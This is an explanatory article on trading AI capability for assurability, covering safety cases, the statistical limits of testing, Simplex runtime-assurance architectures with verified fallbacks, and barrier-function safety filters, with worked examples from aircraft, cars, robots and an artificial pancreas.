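# Choosing less capable AI designs because they are easier to assure

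## Why a simpler system can be easier to assure

Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) choose a less capable design so that people can show, with evidence, that the system will stay within stated limits. They may back up a more capable controller with a simple, well-understood one, or let a program recommend actions but leave a person to take them. Much of the reasoning behind such designs comes from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where a software fault can kill people. Engineers now apply it to systems built on large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, write code and operate other software. The assurance cost is the performance, speed, money or market share that a developer gives up for a design that is easier to assure.

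Assurance means justified confidence, backed by evidence others can check, that a system meets a stated requirement. It concerns what people have good reason to believe about a system, which can differ from how the system will behave. A neural network might fly an aircraft for forty years without a fault, but nobody would have assurance of that on its first day. A designer can therefore choose a weaker system without thinking the stronger one is dangerous, because nobody can show that the stronger one is safe.

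### Safety cases, specifications and proof

Several industries present the evidence in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes this as a report that argues step by step, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) divides a safety case into a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument that links them. The argument is easy to neglect, but good results from last month's tests support a claim about next year's operation only if there is some reason to expect conditions then to be similar.

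*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition from the safety literature that requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Simpler designs make it easier to write a comprehensible case, and such cases may be getting rarer. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) warns that a safety case used to be decent evidence that its writers understood the system. It warns that this is no longer true when developers work under time pressure and AI drafts the documents, because the argument can be coherent without anyone understanding it.

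A safety case needs a definite claim to support, which a specification provides by stating precisely what the system must always or never do. For a program that sorts lists, the specification might be that the output contains exactly the items of the input, in ascending order. An engineer can check the program against this specification by testing or by proof. Testing means running the program on chosen lists and comparing each output with the specification. Proof means constructing a mathematical argument, which a computer can often check, that the program meets the specification on every list. A thousand successful tests show that the program works on those thousand lists and, by statistical inference, provide evidence about other lists drawn in the same way. A proof also covers lists that nobody thought to test. But it holds only under its assumptions about the hardware and surroundings,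 and if the engineer wrote the wrong specification, a program proved to meet it may still not do what was intended.

### Where testing runs out

Suppose a system fails on each task with probability *p*, independently of earlier tasks. Its chance of completing *n* tasks without failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is approximately e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. A tester who wants 99% confidence that *p* is below 1 in 10,000 needs a run without failures so long that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would complete it only 1% of the time. Setting e^(−*pn*) equal to 0.01 gives *n* = ln 100 / *p* = 4.605 / 0.0001, or about 46,000 tasks. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, tabulate the same figure, along with 30,000 for 95% confidence. Every tenfold cut in the tolerable failure rate multiplies the number of tasks by ten. These figures assume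 no failures during the test; a plan that tolerates one failure needs about 66,000 tasks for 99% confidence.

Running 46,000 tasks may be feasible for software that a company can copy at will, since a thousand copies could do 46 each. But testing becomes impractical at the reliability that aviation demands. Two 1993 papers showed this, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by Butler and Finelli of NASA. Butler and Finelli took a requirement of one chance in a billion of failure during a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of about ten billion hours between failures. The expected wait for one failure is over 1.1 million years with a single copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

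Butler and Finelli also showed that engineers can't avoid impractically long testing by fixing each bug as it turns up, plotting how the failure rate falls, and extrapolating to the rate they need. For one program with published failure data, the fitted curve implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that rate, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing on average.

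Most AI products do not need aviation's numbers, and for them the number of tests matters less than the conditions under which those tests are valid evidence. Ladkin and Littlewood list these conditions, which are strict. The inputs in future use must follow a distribution identical to that of the inputs in the test record. They give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode in which it stops doing its critical job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, but the test record does not contain that combination. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends it, the software will occasionally fail, despite its long clean record. In another of their cases, developers assured the assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning signals at all, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer.

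The testers must also notice every failure, and nothing carried over from one run may affect the next. The failure rate must stay constant too, so a developer who changes the software has, strictly speaking, a new program with no record. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which addresses American defence organisations, therefore treats maintaining assurance as a separate phase of work that lasts as long as the system operates.

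Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that statistics alone are rarely enough and that an assessor usually also needs to know the software's internal design. They add that this knowledge is rarely enough without an operating record, so it supplements testing. Still, designers can do more to make this evidence easier to obtain than any other part, by building a system that people can analyse.

### Complexity, effort and reliability

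In his Turing Award lecture, quoted in *Essence of Software*, the computer scientist Tony Hoare contrasted designs so simple that they obviously have no deficiencies with designs so complicated that they have no obvious ones. Lui Sha, of the University of Illinois, turned this kind of intuition into a small model in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Many engineers believed that software is more robust when several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote, so that an occasional mistake is outvoted. Sha asked whether this diversity was the best use of a limited budget.

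The argument starts from three postulates. Complexity breeds bugs. Bugs are not equal, in that a team finds the obvious ones quickly and the last few only with great labour. And budgets are finite, so three teams on one budget get a third of the effort each. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois, *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, based on Sha's own, give a formula that satisfies the first two postulates:

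R = e^(−*kCt*/*E*)

Here *R* is the probability that the program runs for a time *t* without failing, *C* is its logical complexity, *E* is the effort put into developing it, and *k* is a constant. Sha measures logical complexity in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* by the number of states that somebody has to check. It has little to do with how long the program takes to run.

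If we fix the mission time and choose units so that *kt* = 1, the formula becomes R = e^(−*C*/*E*). A budget of *E* = 10 can then produce any of the following.

| What the budget buys | Complexity | Effort | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 1 | 10 | 0.905 |
| Three versions that vote | 1 each | 3.33 each | 0.833 |
| Three versions with a perfect check on each output | 1 each | 3.33 each | 0.983 |
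| A simple core, with half the budget | 0.1 | 5 | 0.980 |

Each of the three versions gets a third of the effort and has a reliability *r* of e^(−0.3), or 0.741. The vote is correct when at least two versions are correct, which has probability 3*r*² − 2*r*³ = 0.833. Voting is therefore less reliable than a single program on the same budget. The simple core reaches a reliability of e^(−0.1/5) = 0.980 on half the budget.

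The core's reliability is not fully comparable with the others', because the core does less. The Illinois slides illustrate this with power steering. The driver must be able to steer even when the power fails, and a mechanical linkage is enough for that. The powered system makes steering easier, which is desirable but not essential. The figure of 0.980 is the reliability of the linkage. The other half of the budget goes to the full-featured program, whose reliability drops to e^(−1/5), or 0.819, from the 0.905 it would have had with the whole budget. The full-featured program then fails more often but the essential function fails much less often, which is a fair trade when losing the essential function is a disaster and losing the rest is a nuisance.

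Sha chose the model's exponential form because it is simple and fits the postulates, and presents no measurements to show whether failure rates really vary in proportion to *C*/*E*. Reducing complexity and effort to one number each is also a drastic idealisation. The ranking depends on the budget too. With the same formulas, voting overtakes the single program once *E* passes about 22, and the simple core once *E* passes about 130.

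The argument for using diverse versions of a program relies on the doubtful assumption that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli discuss an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence predicts, and the experimenters could reject independence at the 99% confidence level. A team also cannot show by testing that its own versions fail independently. Suppose, as Butler and Finelli do, that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. The team would then assume independence and estimate the system's failure rate at 3 in 10 billion per hour, when the true rate is over 300 times higher.

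The third row of the table assumes instead that some check recognises every wrong output. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a slide summary of the article, notes that Sha admits neither independence nor a perfect check is easy to achieve in practice. The simple core depends on a similar check to detect that the complex part is failing and hand over in time, but the model leaves this out. The model supports the fairly modest conclusion that when a small part of a system's job carries most of the danger, effort spent on a simple component for that part achieves more than the same effort spread over everything.

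### What a large language model lacks

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that engineers can assure traditional software because they know exactly how it works. That knowledge depends on a complete specification and a structure small enough to analyse, and a large language model has neither.

First, a system is harder to assure when its task is hard to specify. A user might ask an LLM to rearrange a business trip and write to everyone affected. Nobody can list in advance every property that a good result must have, and two sensible people may disagree about a particular result. Bloomfield and Rushby say that correctness in general office work of this sort is hard to specify and hard to check for; people know it when they see it. This makes testing harder as well as proof, since the statistics above assume that the tester notices every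 failure. Partial specifications can still be precise. For example, a few lines of ordinary code can enforce the rule "Never send a message outside the company", however vague the rest of the task may be.

An engineer who analyses a conventional program follows branches that somebody wrote for a reason. An LLM computes its output from billions of numbers adjusted by training, and no identifiable group of them implements a given requirement. It also has far more cases to check than any system that anyone has proved correct. More training does not obviously help. Developers train models to suppress harmful and useless outputs, but Bloomfield and Rushby expect the result to stay imperfect, because the defects are very numerous and each is rare. Testing is worst at finding such defects. Assurance is even harder for a company that builds a product on somebody else's model. Barrett and colleagues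 considered a fictional robot maker that wants to use an AI coding agent, and found that the company would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which the leading developers do not currently make available.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers should stop trying to make the model trustworthy and instead assure the system around it. The designer then treats the model as an untrusted component, capable but with behaviour nobody can verify, and gives up some of what it could do so that the safety argument need not depend on the model.

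Designers can limit an AI system in four main ways to make it easier to assure. They can add a fallback, a simpler behaviour that takes over when the untrusted component is not allowed to act. In Sha's Simplex architecture, the fallback is a simple, carefully verified controller. They can add a safety filter, which leaves the untrusted component in charge but changes its proposed actions only as much as safety requires. They can also restrict the available actions. For example, an LLM agent, which pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools, cannot send email if it has no tool for doing so. The most drastic option is a tool-like system, which answers, predicts or advises when asked and leaves action to people or fixed code.

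## Switching to a verified fallback controller

Sha uses two sorting programs to show how a system can benefit from an unverified program without depending on it. One is slow but simple enough to prove correct, and the other is fast but too complicated to verify. A small verified wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, delete or change any, and then checks the order in a single pass. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the system always sorts correctly and usually does so quickly.

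An autopilot has no such check, because nobody can look at one movement of an aircraft's elevator and tell whether it was the correct one. It is often possible, though, to tell whether a simple controller could still bring the aircraft back under control afterwards. The Simplex architecture relies on this easier check. Each control cycle has the same steps:

1. The untrusted controller, often a neural network, proposes a command.
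2. The gate, which the Simplex literature calls the decision module, predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. If the fallback could still keep the system safe from that state, the gate lets the command through.
4. If not, the fallback takes over at once, while it still can.

Engineers call this runtime assurance, which means checking an untrusted component while the system runs and overriding it if necessary. The method has spread to flight control and spacecraft, according to *GURU* (2026), which applies it to a hierarchy of learned agents. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for machines with learned controllers because realistic ones cannot yet be fully verified.

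Sha's main real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose flight control software includes two controllers. The normal controller is sophisticated, was written for the 777, and delivers optimised control over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws originally developed for the Boeing 747, which had by then been in service for over 25 years. Sha describes this controller as simple, reliable and well understood. For the aircraft to benefit from both, the normal controller should keep it within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable. Confidence in the secondary controller comes partly from its long record on a different aircraft.

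### The recoverable set

The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. To define it exactly, let *s* be the state of the system (for a car, its position and speed), and let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the state one cycle after action *a*. Write β(*s*) for the action that the fallback would take in state *s*, and *U* for the set of unsafe states. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the recoverable set *R* as the largest set of states with two properties:

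- No state in *R* is in *U*.
- If *s* is in *R*, then *f*(*s*, β(*s*)) is also in *R*.

The gate allows an action *a* only if *f*(*s*, *a*) is in *R*. This is enough to prove that a system that starts in *R* stays safe, however the untrusted controller works. Suppose the system is in *R*. If the gate allows the proposed action, the next state is in *R* because the gate checked that it would be. If the gate refuses, the fallback acts, and the next state is in *R* by the second property. By induction the system never leaves *R*, so by the first property it is never unsafe.

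A state can be safe but unrecoverable. For example, a car one metre from a wall at motorway speed has not yet hit anything, but it cannot brake in time. A gate that switched to the fallback controller only after the state became unsafe would therefore always act too late.

The proof also works for any smaller set that has the same two properties. This is useful because engineers can rarely compute *R* exactly. If their estimate is too small, the fallback sometimes takes over unnecessarily, which reduces performance. If their estimate includes states from which the fallback cannot recover, the guarantee no longer holds. They therefore choose methods that underestimate *R* rather than overestimate it.

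### How the fallback's quality sets the cost

Consider a car with an untrusted driving program and a fallback that simply brakes. From speed *v*, a car that brakes at a constant rate *b* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*b*), so its state is recoverable if the clear road ahead is at least that long. The gate checks every 0.1 seconds. Assume that the car holds its speed until the next check. It then needs a clear distance of

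0.1*v* + *v*²/(2*b*).

At 20 m/s, a fallback that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 2 + 25 = 27 m to stop, while one that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 2 + 50 = 52 m. With the weaker fallback, the gate must therefore also take control from the driving program when an obstacle is between 27 and 52 m away, even though the program itself has not changed. To stay in control with only 27 m clear, the program must slow by 28%, to about 14.3 m/s.

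The check interval matters much less here. Doubling it to 0.2 seconds adds 2 m, while halving the braking adds 25 m. These figures assume constant speed. If the driving program might be accelerating at 3 m/s² when the gate checks, the stronger fallback needs about 0.8 m more.

The performance that a Simplex design gives up for assurance therefore depends on the fallback and on where the system operates, as well as on the untrusted controller. On an empty road neither fallback would ever act, so the weaker one would not reduce performance, but in city traffic it might be in control for much of the journey.

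*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) measures a similar trade-off on a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. The robot had two fallbacks, both versions of a simple path-following controller. The one that drove at 1 m/s could recover from more states than the one that drove at 1.5 m/s, but took longer to return to the path. Each was tested in 1,000 simulations in which the main controller's steering was reversed for three seconds. With the slower fallback, the robot had drifted 0.406 m on average when the gate stepped in, and recovery took 2.8 seconds. With the faster one, the gate stepped in at 0.392 m, and recovery took 2.3 seconds. When the gate could choose between them, recovery took 2.5 seconds and the gate stepped in at 0.439 m, which let the main controller drift about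 8% further than the slower fallback alone allowed.

### How engineers compute the set

For a braking car, the recoverable set can be calculated with school physics. Most systems have more variables and equations that are harder to work with. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) criticize much of the literature for simply assuming that the fallback has been verified and the switching rule is correct. Without verification, they point out, all the safety guarantees are lost. Engineers have three main methods of verification.

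The oldest method uses a Lyapunov function, which is like a measure of energy that always decreases under the fallback. Suppose the system under the fallback obeys the linear equation d*x*/d*t* = *Ax*, where *x* lists the deviations from the desired state. The engineer looks for a matrix *P* such that *V*(*x*) = *x*ᵀ*Px* is positive and decreasing everywhere except at the desired state. Solving *A*ᵀ*P* + *PA* = −*Q* for some positive definite matrix *Q* gives such a *P*, since *V* then changes at the rate −*x*ᵀ*Qx*. If *V* starts below a level *c*, it stays below *c*. The engineer picks the largest *c* for which the region *V* ≤ *c* contains no unsafe state, and that region has both properties of a recoverable set.

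The region is always an ellipsoid, whatever the shape of the true recoverable set. Phan and colleagues used one for a pole balanced on a moving cart, where the pole must stay within 15 degrees of vertical. Their matrix implies that the ellipsoid only includes tilts of up to about 9.8 degrees when the cart and pole are at rest and the cart is at the centre of its track.

Reachability analysis can find recoverable sets with more complicated shapes. A computer takes a small block of starting states and calculates a tube that contains every path the system could take from them under the fallback. If the tube avoids all unsafe states and ends inside a region already known to be recoverable, the computer adds the whole block to the recoverable set. If not, it splits the block and repeats the calculation on the pieces. Jäger and colleagues started from an ellipsoid and enlarged it this way, taking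 about 100 minutes on a laptop for each fallback.

The tube must contain every possible path, so each step of the calculation rounds outwards. The rounding accumulates, which can make the recoverable set smaller than necessary and cause needless switching. Maderbacher and colleagues reduce this switching while the system runs. When their gate blocks an action, the fallback takes over, and the computer then analyses the state that the action would have led to. If it can prove that the fallback would have recovered from that state, it adds the state to the recoverable set, so the gate will allow the action next time. If it can't, it searches for a short sequence of commands that would steer the system back, and adds any it finds to the fallback.

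The third method is to find a barrier certificate, a function *h* of the state that is negative in every unsafe state and never falls from positive to negative while the fallback is in control. The usual way to ensure this is to require d*h*/d*t* ≥ −σ(*h*), where σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. As *h* approaches zero, the rate at which it may fall also approaches zero. All states with *h* > 0 are therefore recoverable.

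### Barrier-based Simplex

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) derives a switching rule from a barrier certificate that takes little computation to evaluate. In earlier work with barrier certificates, the gate calculated every state reachable within the next cycle, which is slow. Here, the gate instead approximates the value of *h* one cycle ahead with a Taylor polynomial and subtracts the largest possible approximation error. The fallback takes over if the result is zero or less, or if the state is so near the edge of its permitted range that the error bound might not hold. The paper proves that this rule catches every action that could lead to an unsafe or unrecoverable state, including unsafe states between checks.

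They tested it on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. The voltage from the solar panels had to stay within 3% of 480 volts. The fallback was a type of controller power engineers have long used, and the untrusted controller was a neural network. The cycle lasted 3.2 milliseconds.

One test measured how early the gate acts by connecting a controller that only raised the voltage. Over 100 runs, the fallback took over after 127.4 cycles on average, and without it the voltage would have exceeded the limit after 130.2. The switch therefore came about three cycles, or roughly a hundredth of a second, before it was necessary.

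When both controllers started from the same 100 states in each of three network layouts, the fallback took between 42% and 52% longer than the neural network to settle the voltage, and its remaining error was almost four times as large. An operator who used only the verified controller would always get this slower, less accurate control. Simplex avoided that loss of performance in these runs because the neural network never triggered a switch.

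For each layout, the researchers searched 100,000 starting states for small input disturbances that would make the neural network fail, and found between five and eight. Every one led to a voltage violation when the network ran alone, but none did when the gate was active. Once the gate switched to the fallback, the fallback kept control for an average of 7 to 19 cycles, depending on the layout and on how cautiously the gate handed control back. The gate therefore protected against faults too rare for ordinary testing to find easily.

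### Neural Simplex

In the original Simplex designs, the fallback kept control until somebody manually re-enabled the main controller. That is acceptable for an aircraft that can land and have its software repaired, but after one mistake the system must do without the better controller for the rest of the mission. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex adds a rule for returning control to the main controller, a neural network, and retrains it while the fallback is in control.

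Their simplest example is a small wheeled rover that must reach a target without hitting obstacles. When the gate blocks an action, the fallback brakes to a stop, picks a safe direction at random and drives that way. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s, the fallback takes over if an obstacle would be closer than 0.41 m after the next cycle. It returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The gap between the two distances ensures the gate will not block another action for at least four cycles.

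While the fallback drives, the neural network keeps proposing actions, and a simulator computes what effect they would have had. The training algorithm gives a large penalty for each proposal that the gate would reject. Phan and colleagues found that this penalty was essential. In the pole-balancing task, they also tried replacing each bad action with the fallback's action and training on that. The resulting networks, which had never been trained on the consequences of a bad action, proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while the networks trained with penalties never did.

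The table gives results for the rover, the pole and an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to a person with diabetes. The last two columns cover runs of the network alone from 1,000 random starting states.

| System | Runs with the gate active | Runs in which the fallback acted | Network alone, before retraining: runs with an unrecoverable action | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
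| Rover | 10,000 | 456 | 100 | 8 |
| Artificial pancreas | 10,000 | 250 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Balancing pole | 2,000 | 28 | 976 | 0 |

The researchers deliberately under-trained the networks for the pancreas and the pole, so only the rover's figures are evidence of how often a reasonably trained network needs its fallback. The rover's fallback acted in only 4.6% of runs, but when it did, it was in control for 156 cycles on average, longer than the average test run of about 139 cycles.

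Retraining reduced this drawback. After about 71,000 updates, the rover's network reached the target in 970 of 1,000 test runs, up from 865. Three million further updates of ordinary training raised the figure only to 879, and 78 runs still included an unrecoverable action. Phan and colleagues attribute the difference to the retraining data, which came mostly from situations near the boundary of the recoverable set. However, the obstacles were in the same places throughout, so the experiment does not show that retraining helps as much when they are elsewhere.

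Retraining a network normally invalidates its test record, but this doesn't affect the safety argument for Neural Simplex, because that argument depends on the fallback and the gate, which retraining doesn't change.

### Black-Box Simplex

Both of these designs need a fallback verified in advance, and for many systems nobody knows how to build one. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) removes this requirement, so the fallback can be another neural network, even one that makes mistakes.

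In every cycle, the untrusted controller proposes one command. The fallback extends it into a plan, a sequence of commands meant to end in a situation that will stay safe indefinitely. The gate simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe throughout, the gate carries out the first command and stores the rest. If the plan is unsafe or arrives late, the gate discards it and carries out the next command from the stored plan, which it has already checked.

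The system therefore always holds a plan that has passed the check. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do, if it starts with a safe plan and the gate never accepts an unsafe one. They note that a gate could satisfy this theorem by rejecting everything, so they prove a second theorem about performance. It shows that the gate never intervenes if every command from the untrusted controller is recoverable, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the gate accepts every safe plan.

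In the first test, 12 simulated robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. The gate rejected the proposed plan ten times, but all the robots still arrived. The smallest distance between any two was 1.724 units, just above the required 1.7.

In the second test, groups of simulated F-16 aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle on collision courses. The fallback was a set of neural networks adapted from a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for pairs of aircraft. When these networks alone controlled three aircraft, two of them passed within 175 feet of each other, well under the 500-foot threshold for a near collision. Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept the aircraft at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone failed again, and Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

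In the test with four aircraft, the unverified collision-avoidance networks were safe on their own, but they kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart and sent them on long detours. Under Black-Box Simplex, the aircraft came within 1,600 feet of each other and flew much straighter, because the gate intervened only when it had no safe plan that began with the direct route. Adding a check made the system both safer and less restrictive than the networks alone.

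The drawback is that the gate needs much more computation and an accurate simulation. Mehmood and colleagues' simulator ran 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. One laptop simulating 15 aircraft in turn would get through only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions, so a real system would need faster or parallel computers. The half-foot margin is also meaningful only in a simulation, where the gate's model of the aircraft is exactly right.

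| | Original Simplex | Barrier-based | Neural | Black-Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback verified in advance? | Yes | Yes, by a barrier certificate | Yes | No |
| What the gate checks | The next state | A bound on *h* one cycle ahead | The next state | A complete plan |
| Does control return to the untrusted controller? | Only when someone re-enables it | Automatically | Automatically, after retraining | Automatically, with the next safe plan |

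### Where the design breaks

Sha lists three conditions that a Simplex system must meet. Faults in the untrusted component must not be able to corrupt the fallback or the gate. The fallback must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault that the designers have planned for. The first condition is hard to meet if all the software shares one computer, because an operating system crash would also stop the fallback. For this reason, Sha's group has worked on putting the fallback on a separate programmable chip.

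The proof can also fail when every component works as intended, because the model of the physical system is wrong. In the earlier example of the car at 20 m/s, the gate might assume braking at 8 m/s² when the wet road limits it to 6 m/s². The gate lets the car keep its speed until the obstacle is 27 m away. The car travels 2 m before the brakes come on and another 25 m while braking, then hits the obstacle at 10 m/s.

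Jäger and colleagues had this problem with their delivery robot. Their gate at first predicted one 0.05-second cycle ahead. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, the robot never strayed more than 1 m from its path. In a more realistic simulator, with slipping wheels and noisy sensors, it strayed up to 3.3 m. The real robot strayed 5.4 to 11.4 m, depending on the fallback and the curve.

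They fixed this by having the gate look further ahead and so switch earlier. With a prediction of ten cycles, the real robot stayed within the limit when it had one fallback, but with two it broke the limit three times in 43 interventions. With 15 cycles it had no violations. The longer prediction takes back some of the room the researchers had worked to give the main controller. Because they chose the number of cycles by trial, the claim that the real robot is safe now depends on a modest number of tests. The proof covers only the idealised robot.

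A better approach is to include the model's error in the proof. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, a later version of Damare and colleagues' work, needs only an approximate model with a known bound on its error, and the gate still switches only a few cycles early on average. The engineer must then justify the bound, but this is a smaller and more definite claim than that the model is exact.

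Late switching has much the same effect as a bad model. If a busy processor delayed the gate in the car example by a second, the car would travel 20 m further before braking. The check should therefore be judged by the longest time it can take. On Jäger and colleagues' robot, the check took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, in a 50-millisecond cycle. They consider this acceptable but say that the gap between the average and the worst case needs more analysis, because the longest observed time may not be the longest possible.

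Even a gate that always acts in time can switch too often. If it returns control as soon as the system re-enters the recoverable set, the untrusted controller may immediately repeat its mistake, and control can then pass back and forth many times a second. This can wear out motors and make the ride rough, though it isn't necessarily unsafe, because the gate still checks every action. The usual remedy is to make the condition for handing control back stricter than the condition for taking it, as with the rover's two distances. A stricter condition also keeps the weaker controller in charge for longer. In the microgrid, requiring four quiet cycles before handing control back, instead of two, more than doubled the time the fallback spent in control.

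The gate also needs an accurate estimate of the system's state. Phan and colleagues assume it has one, but sensors can fail. Crenshaw's dissertation, *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008), supervised by Sha, describes a laboratory where small computer-controlled cars kept colliding because the camera system reported their positions incorrectly. Crenshaw redesigned the camera system along Simplex lines, so that it reported a confidence level with each position and the cars stopped when their positions were uncertain. The reported positions were then correct at least 99% of the time. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) goes further by pairing an unverified perception system with a verified one.

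Stopping worked for the laboratory cars because a stationary car is safe in the laboratory, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of aircraft could fly in separate circles until a person intervenes, which works until the fuel runs low. The artificial pancreas is harder still, because its fallback can turn the insulin pump off but cannot remove insulin the patient has already received. The gate must therefore predict, before each dose, whether the patient's blood glucose would later fall below 4 mmol/L even with the pump turned off afterwards, and refuse the dose if it would.

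Turning the pump off also protects only against low glucose. The healthy range in the study is 4 to 11 mmol/L, but the recoverable set is based only on the lower limit, because low glucose is the more immediate danger. A patient whose pump stayed off would meet this specification while their glucose rose above the upper limit. Vehicles have a milder version of the same problem. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that runtime checks mostly concern collisions and road boundaries, so a delivery vehicle can pass all of them and still have too little energy or time to finish its route.

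## Filtering actions while the system runs

A Simplex gate can only accept the untrusted controller's command or hand control to the fallback. If a driving program commands slightly too much speed near an obstacle, the fallback brakes hard, even though slowing down slightly would have been enough. A safety filter instead passes safe commands unchanged and replaces each unsafe one with the closest safe command, so the untrusted controller keeps some influence even at the edge of the recoverable set.

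### The nearest safe action

Engineers often build such filters from a control barrier function. Suppose the state *x* changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*,

where *u* is the command, *f*(*x*) is how the state would change if the command were zero, and *g*(*x*) is the effect of each unit of command. The engineer picks a function *h* that is zero or positive in the states where the system should stay, and negative everywhere else. The filter accepts a command only if

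∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)).

Here ∇*h*(*x*) is the gradient of *h*, so the left side is the rate at which *h* changes. As in a barrier certificate, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so *h* must not decrease at the edge of the permitted region. A certificate has to satisfy the inequality under one particular fallback, whereas a control barrier function only requires that, in each permitted state, the actuators can carry out some command that satisfies it.

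In every cycle the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖*u* − *r*‖² over all *u* in *U* that satisfy the inequality,

where *r* is the requested command, *U* is the set of commands the actuators can carry out, and ‖*u* − *r*‖ is the distance between the two commands. The inequality is linear in *u*, which makes this a quadratic programme, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain why the system then never leaves the permitted region, so long as the problem always has a solution.

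Take a cart on a track whose position *x* must stay below 10 m, and let the command be its velocity, so that d*x*/d*t* = *u*. With *h* = 10 − *x* and α(*h*) = 0.5*h*, the inequality becomes

*u* ≤ 0.5(10 − *x*).

At *x* = 2 the limit is 4 m/s, so the filter allows a request for 3 m/s. At *x* = 8 the limit is 1 m/s, so the filter cuts the same request to 1 m/s.

The constant 0.5, which we call γ, sets how early the filter acts. The cart is always at least 1/γ seconds from the limit at its current speed. The table shows a cart whose controller requests 3 m/s throughout.

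| γ | Least time to the limit at current speed | Filter starts to slow the cart at | Hardest braking | Time from *x* = 2 to *x* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 s | *x* = 4 | 1.5 m/s² | 4.3 s |
| 1 | 1 s | *x* = 7 | 3 m/s² | 2.8 s |
| 2 | 0.5 s | *x* = 8.5 | 6 m/s² | 2.4 s |

Without a filter the trip would take 2.3 seconds, so a large γ barely slows the cart. But it leaves only half a second to respond if something goes wrong, and it relies on brakes that the cart may not have.

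A large γ also requires frequent checks. With γ = 2 and one check per second, a cart at *x* = 9 is allowed to travel at 2 m/s, so it could be at 11 by the next check. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2024) gives the general condition, which for this cart means that γ must be less than one divided by the interval between checks.

Uncertainty makes the limit stricter. If wind can push the cart at up to 0.3 m/s in either direction, the filter must assume the worst case and require *u* ≤ 0.5(10 − *x*) − 0.3. On a calm day, the cart would stop at 9.4 m and never use the last 60 cm of track.

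Real vehicles cannot set their velocity directly. An acceleration command has no immediate effect on the rate at which 10 − *x* changes, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. The function *h* must therefore include speed. For a car at distance *d* from a wall, moving at speed *v* and able to brake at up to 1 m/s², Hobbs and colleagues' example amounts to *h* = 2*d* − *v*². This is zero exactly when the car needs all the remaining distance to stop, as in the braking example for Simplex. With α(*h*) = 0.5*h*, a car moving at 2 m/s may accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s² when it is 8 m from the wall. At 3 m it must brake at 0.75 m/s² or harder, and at 2 m it must brake as hard as it can.

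Hobbs and colleagues simulated both kinds of design on this problem, with a controller that always commanded full acceleration. The Simplex versions allowed full acceleration until the last moment, then switched to full braking. The filters reduced acceleration gradually and were slightly more cautious, because α begins to restrict the command before the system reaches the edge.

Such a filter can work with little information about the untrusted component. At the Robotarium, a laboratory with a swarm of small robots, anyone may upload a program to control them. Checking every program in advance would take the staff far too long, so a barrier-based filter keeps the robots from colliding whatever the programs do. The laboratory can calculate the permitted region in advance because it plans the robots' motion with a model like the cart's, in which the command is a velocity.

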